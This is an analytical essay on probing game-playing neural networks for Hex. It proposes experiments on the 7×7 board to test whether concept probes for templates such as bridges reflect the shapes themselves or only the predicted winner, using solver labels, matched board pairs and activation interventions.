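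Proving the length of a win would require an upper and a lower bound. The depth that Anshelevich assigned to virtual connections could supply the upper bound. On the 7×7 board, a virtual connection of depth 24 between Black's sides after the first move would prove that Black can win within 25 moves. The lower bound would require proving that White can hold out for more than 23 moves against every opening, which an ordinary win-or-loss solver does not do.

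## Would a probe for the exact outcome agree with the concept findings?

No study published by October 2026 appears to have trained probes on solver-proved Hex outcomes, so any answer is for now an inference from published results. Two studies come close. *Logic-based AI for Interpretable Board Game Winner Prediction with Tsetlin Machine* (2022) predicts the winner of a 6×6 position with an interpretable method, but its input is the board, not the activations of a self-play network. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* compares network outputs with a solver but trains no probes.

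An outcome probe would probably agree in part with the concept findings. It would probably be most accurate in the final layers, where the 2022 study found the short-term concepts. But some of that agreement could be automatic, because a short-term template nearly always settles who wins. The concept probes may have detected the win instead of the template.

### A win is a connection between the sides

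With White to move, Black wins a position exactly when Black's two sides have a virtual connection. This follows from Anshelevich's definition when the carrier is the set of all empty cells, because the sub-game is then the rest of the game. With Black to move, a semi-connection between the sides is enough.

Because Hex has no draws, whenever White is to move, either Black has a virtual connection between the black sides or White has a semi-connection between the white sides, but not both.

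The exact outcome is therefore like a bridge in that it concerns a guaranteed connection, but between two sides of the board rather than two stones. It is much harder to compute because the connection may need any number of cells in any arrangement, while a bridge needs only two empty cells. A network could detect every template in the 2022 study and still predict the wrong winner, for instance because two of the connections it detects share a cell.

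The equivalence depends on the general definition of a virtual connection. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) uses a narrower definition based on pairs of empty cells, where a player answers a move in one cell by taking the other. It also treats every virtual connection as a composition of bridges. Pairs would be convenient labels for a probe, but a program that looked only for pairs could label some won positions as unconnected, because Black may also win with replies that depend on earlier moves.

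The overlap between connecting and winning also limits what the attention maps from 19×19 Hex can show. In the first of the two maps that Ju and colleagues show, White moves next and the network attends to the black stones that secure Black's win. Those stones belong to a virtual connection between Black's sides, so we cannot tell from the map whether the network was tracking the connection or the winner.

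### What a short-term label reveals about the winner

In the short-term version of the bridge between d4 and e5, Black's sides have a virtual connection with carrier {e4, d5}, so Black wins no matter who moves next. The same result holds for a crescent, a trapezoid or a span joined to both sides, and for an edge template whose stone is already joined to the opposite side.

The ladder templates also favour one player, so each of the seven short-term concepts comes with a probable winner.

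Some of the boards that Lovering and colleagues generated with an intrusion are an exception. The owner of a bridge joined to both sides is guaranteed to win unless White holds one of the bridge's two cells and moves next. In that case, White can break the link, and the winner depends on the rest of the board.

How much a probe could gain from this depends on the negative boards. Suppose the owner wins every positive board and a share q of the negative ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A probe that answers "template present" whenever the owner is winning has an accuracy of

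1 − q/2

If the owner wins half of the negative boards, the probe is right 75% of the time without any information about the template. If the owner wins a tenth of them, it is right 95% of the time. If the owner wins them all, it does no better than guessing.

Lovering and colleagues do not report who wins the negative boards. If the program moved only the template's stones and left the chains to the edges in place, the owner would often have an easy win anyway, and q would be high. If the program scattered the chains as well, q would depend mainly on how many stones each player had. The team has released its code and example boards, so a solver could be run on the negative boards to find out who wins them.

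The scrambled control does not protect against this problem. Scrambling breaks up the winning connection along with the template, so the control probe also loses the information about the winner. A probe that detected only the winner would still score higher than its control, and the difference would count as selectivity for the template.

Mixing the colours and turns would partly protect against this. The value head estimates the result for the player to move, so a winning bridge should have a value near +1 when its owner moves next and near −1 when the opponent does. If the boards contained both cases equally often, a weighted sum could not identify the bridge from this value alone. The weighted sum might still use a feature that shows the game is nearly over, since short-term boards are also close to the end.

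Researchers could separate these two possibilities in Connect Four. The solver used in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* gives each position a score whose sign shows who wins and whose size shows how early in the game the win comes. A player who can win immediately scores 15 with 13 discs on the board, but 5 with 33 discs. Researchers could therefore train one probe on the winner, which is all MoHex's solver provides, and another on how early the win comes.

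### An invented example

The table describes three invented sets of 1,000 boards. In each set, half the boards contain the template. The bottom row gives the accuracy of a probe that detects only whether the template's owner is winning and answers "present" if so.

| Template | Position | Short-term boards | All boards won | Balanced boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Won | 500 | 500 | 250 |
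| Present | Lost | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Absent | Won | 100 | 500 | 250 |
| Absent | Lost | 400 | 0 | 250 |
| Accuracy from the outcome alone | | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Of the short-term boards, the probe correctly classifies all 500 with the template and 400 of those without it. If a control on scrambled boards were right 55% of the time, the probe's selectivity would be 35 points, which would look like strong evidence for the template.

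On the balanced boards, the probe still predicts "present" for every won position, but half of those positions have no template. It correctly classifies 250 boards with the template and 250 without it, which is no better than guessing. A probe that detected the template itself would be as accurate as before.

Short-term boards cannot be balanced this way if the template is intact, because a template joined to both sides is a win, which rules out the combination "present and lost". Researchers can instead compare only won positions, as in the fourth column. For example, both kinds of board could have Black to move and two black chains that almost meet, with a bridge between them on one board and a single connecting cell on the other. Black wins on both, so the winner does not distinguish them.

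Long-term boards can have all four combinations, since an unattached bridge may belong to either the winner or the loser. The template might still make a win somewhat more likely, so the proportions should be checked with a solver. But the shortcut is much weaker on these boards, so the long-term results are better evidence that the network represents the shapes themselves, even though their selectivity was slightly lower.

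Researchers could test the existing short-term probes, without any new training, on boards that are all won. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the probes had relied on the outcome.

### Another explanation for the late layers

The short-term probes may have been most accurate in the final layers because they relied on the outcome, which the value head has to extract from those layers. This explanation is a narrower version of the comparison Lovering and colleagues make with task-specific features in language models.

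The other main explanation is that the network needs more layers to combine information from across the board. *From Images to Connections* (2023) found that convolutional Hex networks tend to make mistakes on patterns whose parts are far apart, while networks that represent the board as a graph avoid these mistakes. This supports the idea that distant connections are difficult, but it is weak evidence about grubby, a fully connected network.

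Using only won boards would help separate these explanations. If the late peak comes from the outcome, it should shrink or disappear. If it arises because recognising a bridge joined to two distant sides takes many layers, it should remain. Both effects could also contribute, and the peak would then shrink but stay in the same place.

### Dead cells and forced tests

The agent's weaker results on dead cells don't imply that it predicts the wrong winner. The network can handle a dead cell correctly by outputting the same value whichever colour fills it, without an activation that marks the cell as dead. A probe trained to find such an activation could therefore fail even if the network's value for every position were exact.

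Playing in a dead cell is also often harmless. It amounts to passing, so Black still wins afterwards exactly when Black's sides already had a virtual connection. If they had only a semi-connection, Black needed the turn, so wasting it loses the game. In a position that Black has already lost, every move loses, so wasting one doesn't change the theoretical result.

At the end of training, the agent wasted moves in about a quarter of the tests for negative concepts. A solver could check whether each of these moves changed who wins. If nearly all of them left the outcome unchanged, the agent could be poor at identifying dead cells and still be excellent at keeping its wins. If many turned wins into losses, the same test result would show a serious weakness.

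The forced tests for positive concepts have a different limitation. After White intrudes on the bridge at e4, Black is winning, but only one move keeps the win. An agent that passes the test is still winning after its move, so its policy regret in that position is zero. It could pass even if its value head wrongly rated the position as lost, because the search can find the winning move by following the rules.

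Every correctly built forced position is also a win for the player being tested. An agent that represented every Hex position as a win would therefore be right about all of these forced positions. So the tests cannot show whether an agent distinguishes won positions from lost ones, which is what an outcome probe would measure.

### A decisive experiment on the 7×7 board

The 7×7 board is large enough to contain all the templates and small enough for a solver to label thousands of positions. MoHex's solver takes less than a minute on average for most positions. At one minute each, 10,000 positions would take one process about a week, or 20 processes a little over eight hours. The solver is part of the open-source Hex code listed by the University of Alberta.

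Using Jones's 7×7 agents would keep the experiment close to the 2022 study. The networks of Boige and colleagues would be a useful comparison, because their value errors have been compared with exact outcomes and their code is public. AlphaZero took about 20 hours to four days to train on one graphics card, depending on the amount of search, so researchers could repeat the runs and save checkpoints.

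AVI would be especially informative because it trains without tree search and has no policy head. If probes found bridges in an AVI network, the network could not have learned them by copying a search, as Lovering and colleagues think their agent did. This would show that a network can learn bridges without copying a search. It would not rule out an effect of copying on grubby, since AVI's value targets also differ from AlphaZero's.

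Researchers should take positions from self-play games, random play and generated boards, and report results separately for each. Boige and colleagues' 445 random positions would be too few to train on, because a linear probe on one layer of their networks would have 257 parameters. Researchers should also put all the positions from one game in either the training set or the test set, because consecutive positions are nearly identical.

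#### Controls for easier clues

Three simple features could help a probe predict the winner without any information about virtual connections:

- The player to move has an advantage. The probe should first use only positions with White to move, where "Black wins" means exactly that Black's sides have a virtual connection. A second probe can then cover positions with Black to move.
- The number of stones may also be related to the outcome, particularly on generated boards where one player has extra stones. Won and lost positions should have the same numbers of black and white stones.
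- The player who needs fewer stones to complete a chain is more likely to win. Won and lost positions should match on this shortest path for both players.

The last control is the most important, and it is possible to satisfy all three at once. In both of these positions, White is to move:

| | Bridge | One-cell gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black stones | d1, d2, d3, c5, c6, c7 | d1, d2, d3, d5, d6, d7 |
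| White stones | a4, b4, e4, f4, g4 | a4, b4, c4, e4, g3 |
| Stones Black needs | 1 | 1 |
| Stones White needs | 2 | 2 |
| Winner | Black | White |

In the first position, d3 and c5 form a bridge through c4 and d4, so Black wins. In the second, d4 is the only cell that completes Black's chain. White plays there and joins a4 to e4, which has a bridge to g3 on the right side, so White wins.

A probe that relied on distances or stone counts would give the same answer for both positions in a matched pair. Thousands of these pairs, with varied shapes and locations, would test whether the network represents the safety of a connection. Researchers should also train probes on the raw board, on scrambled boards and on the untrained network.

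#### Comparing the probe with the value head

The researchers would run the outcome probe at every layer and checkpoint, alongside template probes on boards where the winner does not reveal whether the template is present. They should report the full accuracy curves, not just the accuracy at the best layer. Boige and colleagues' networks contain residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so information about a bridge could remain available in later layers even if those layers did not compute it.

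At the last layer, the natural baseline for the probe is the sign of the value head's estimate. Both receive the same activations, but the value head was trained on self-play results and the probe would be trained on exact outcomes. If the probe predicted the winner correctly more often, the network would contain information that its value head did not use well. The value head could also be more accurate than a linear probe, because in Boige and colleagues' networks it has two layers and the probe has only one.

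Their networks also evaluate each board together with a reflected copy and average the outputs. The probe would need the activations from both copies, or the value head would have an unfair advantage.

Positions where the value head predicts the wrong winner would be particularly useful. If it is wrong in 10% of 2,000 test positions, 200 remain for this comparison. A probe that only copied the value head would be wrong in all 200, so one that was right in many of them would have detected separate information about the outcome.

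#### Changing the activations

An intervention could test whether the network uses what the probe detects. A researcher could erase an outcome probe's answer in the same way as a bridge probe's, by moving the activations h onto the probe's boundary. Moving them twice as far reverses the answer instead:

h′ = h − 2((w·h + b) / ‖w‖²) w

The outcome probe has weights w and constant b. After the change, it predicts the opposite outcome with the same confidence. If the network uses this information, its value estimate should move towards the other player, and by more than it does after an equally large change in a random direction.

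A second intervention would test the link between templates and outcomes. The researchers would take two groups of positions that Black wins with White to move and change a middle layer's activations so that a bridge probe no longer detected a bridge. They would then check whether the outcome probe's prediction in a later layer changed.

A solver can form the groups by putting white stones in both cells of the bridge and solving the position again. If Black still wins, the win did not need the bridge, and if Black now loses, the win depended on those cells. A network that computes the winner from connections between stones should respond strongly in the positions where Black now loses and very little in the others.

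#### Results for and against agreement

| Measurement | Evidence for agreement | Evidence against agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by layer | Bridges become detectable before the exact outcome | The exact outcome is detectable before bridges |
| Short-term templates on boards that are all won | Accuracy still peaks in the final layers | Accuracy falls to about 50% in the final layers |
| Outcome probe on matched pairs | Accuracy stays well above 50% | Accuracy falls to about 50% |
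| Removing a bridge from the activations | The predicted winner changes mainly when the win needs the bridge | The prediction does not change, or changes equally in both groups |

The intervention would provide the strongest evidence. Two probes can peak in the same layers for unrelated reasons, but a selective change in the predicted winner would be hard to explain unless the network used the bridge.

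The order in which the probes improve during training would be harder to interpret. An outcome probe might improve well before the bridge probe, because a rough estimate of who needs fewer stones to connect predicts many winners. That would not conflict with the concept findings. The order on matched pairs would be more informative, because rough clues like this don't help predict the winner there.

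Accuracy on the exact outcome could also be low because the network does not encode who wins, or because it encodes this in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. The second explanation would be more likely if the value head predicted the winner correctly much more often than the probe did. If both did badly on the matched pairs while the bridge probe did well, the network would have learned to detect bridges without reliably computing whether they win the game.
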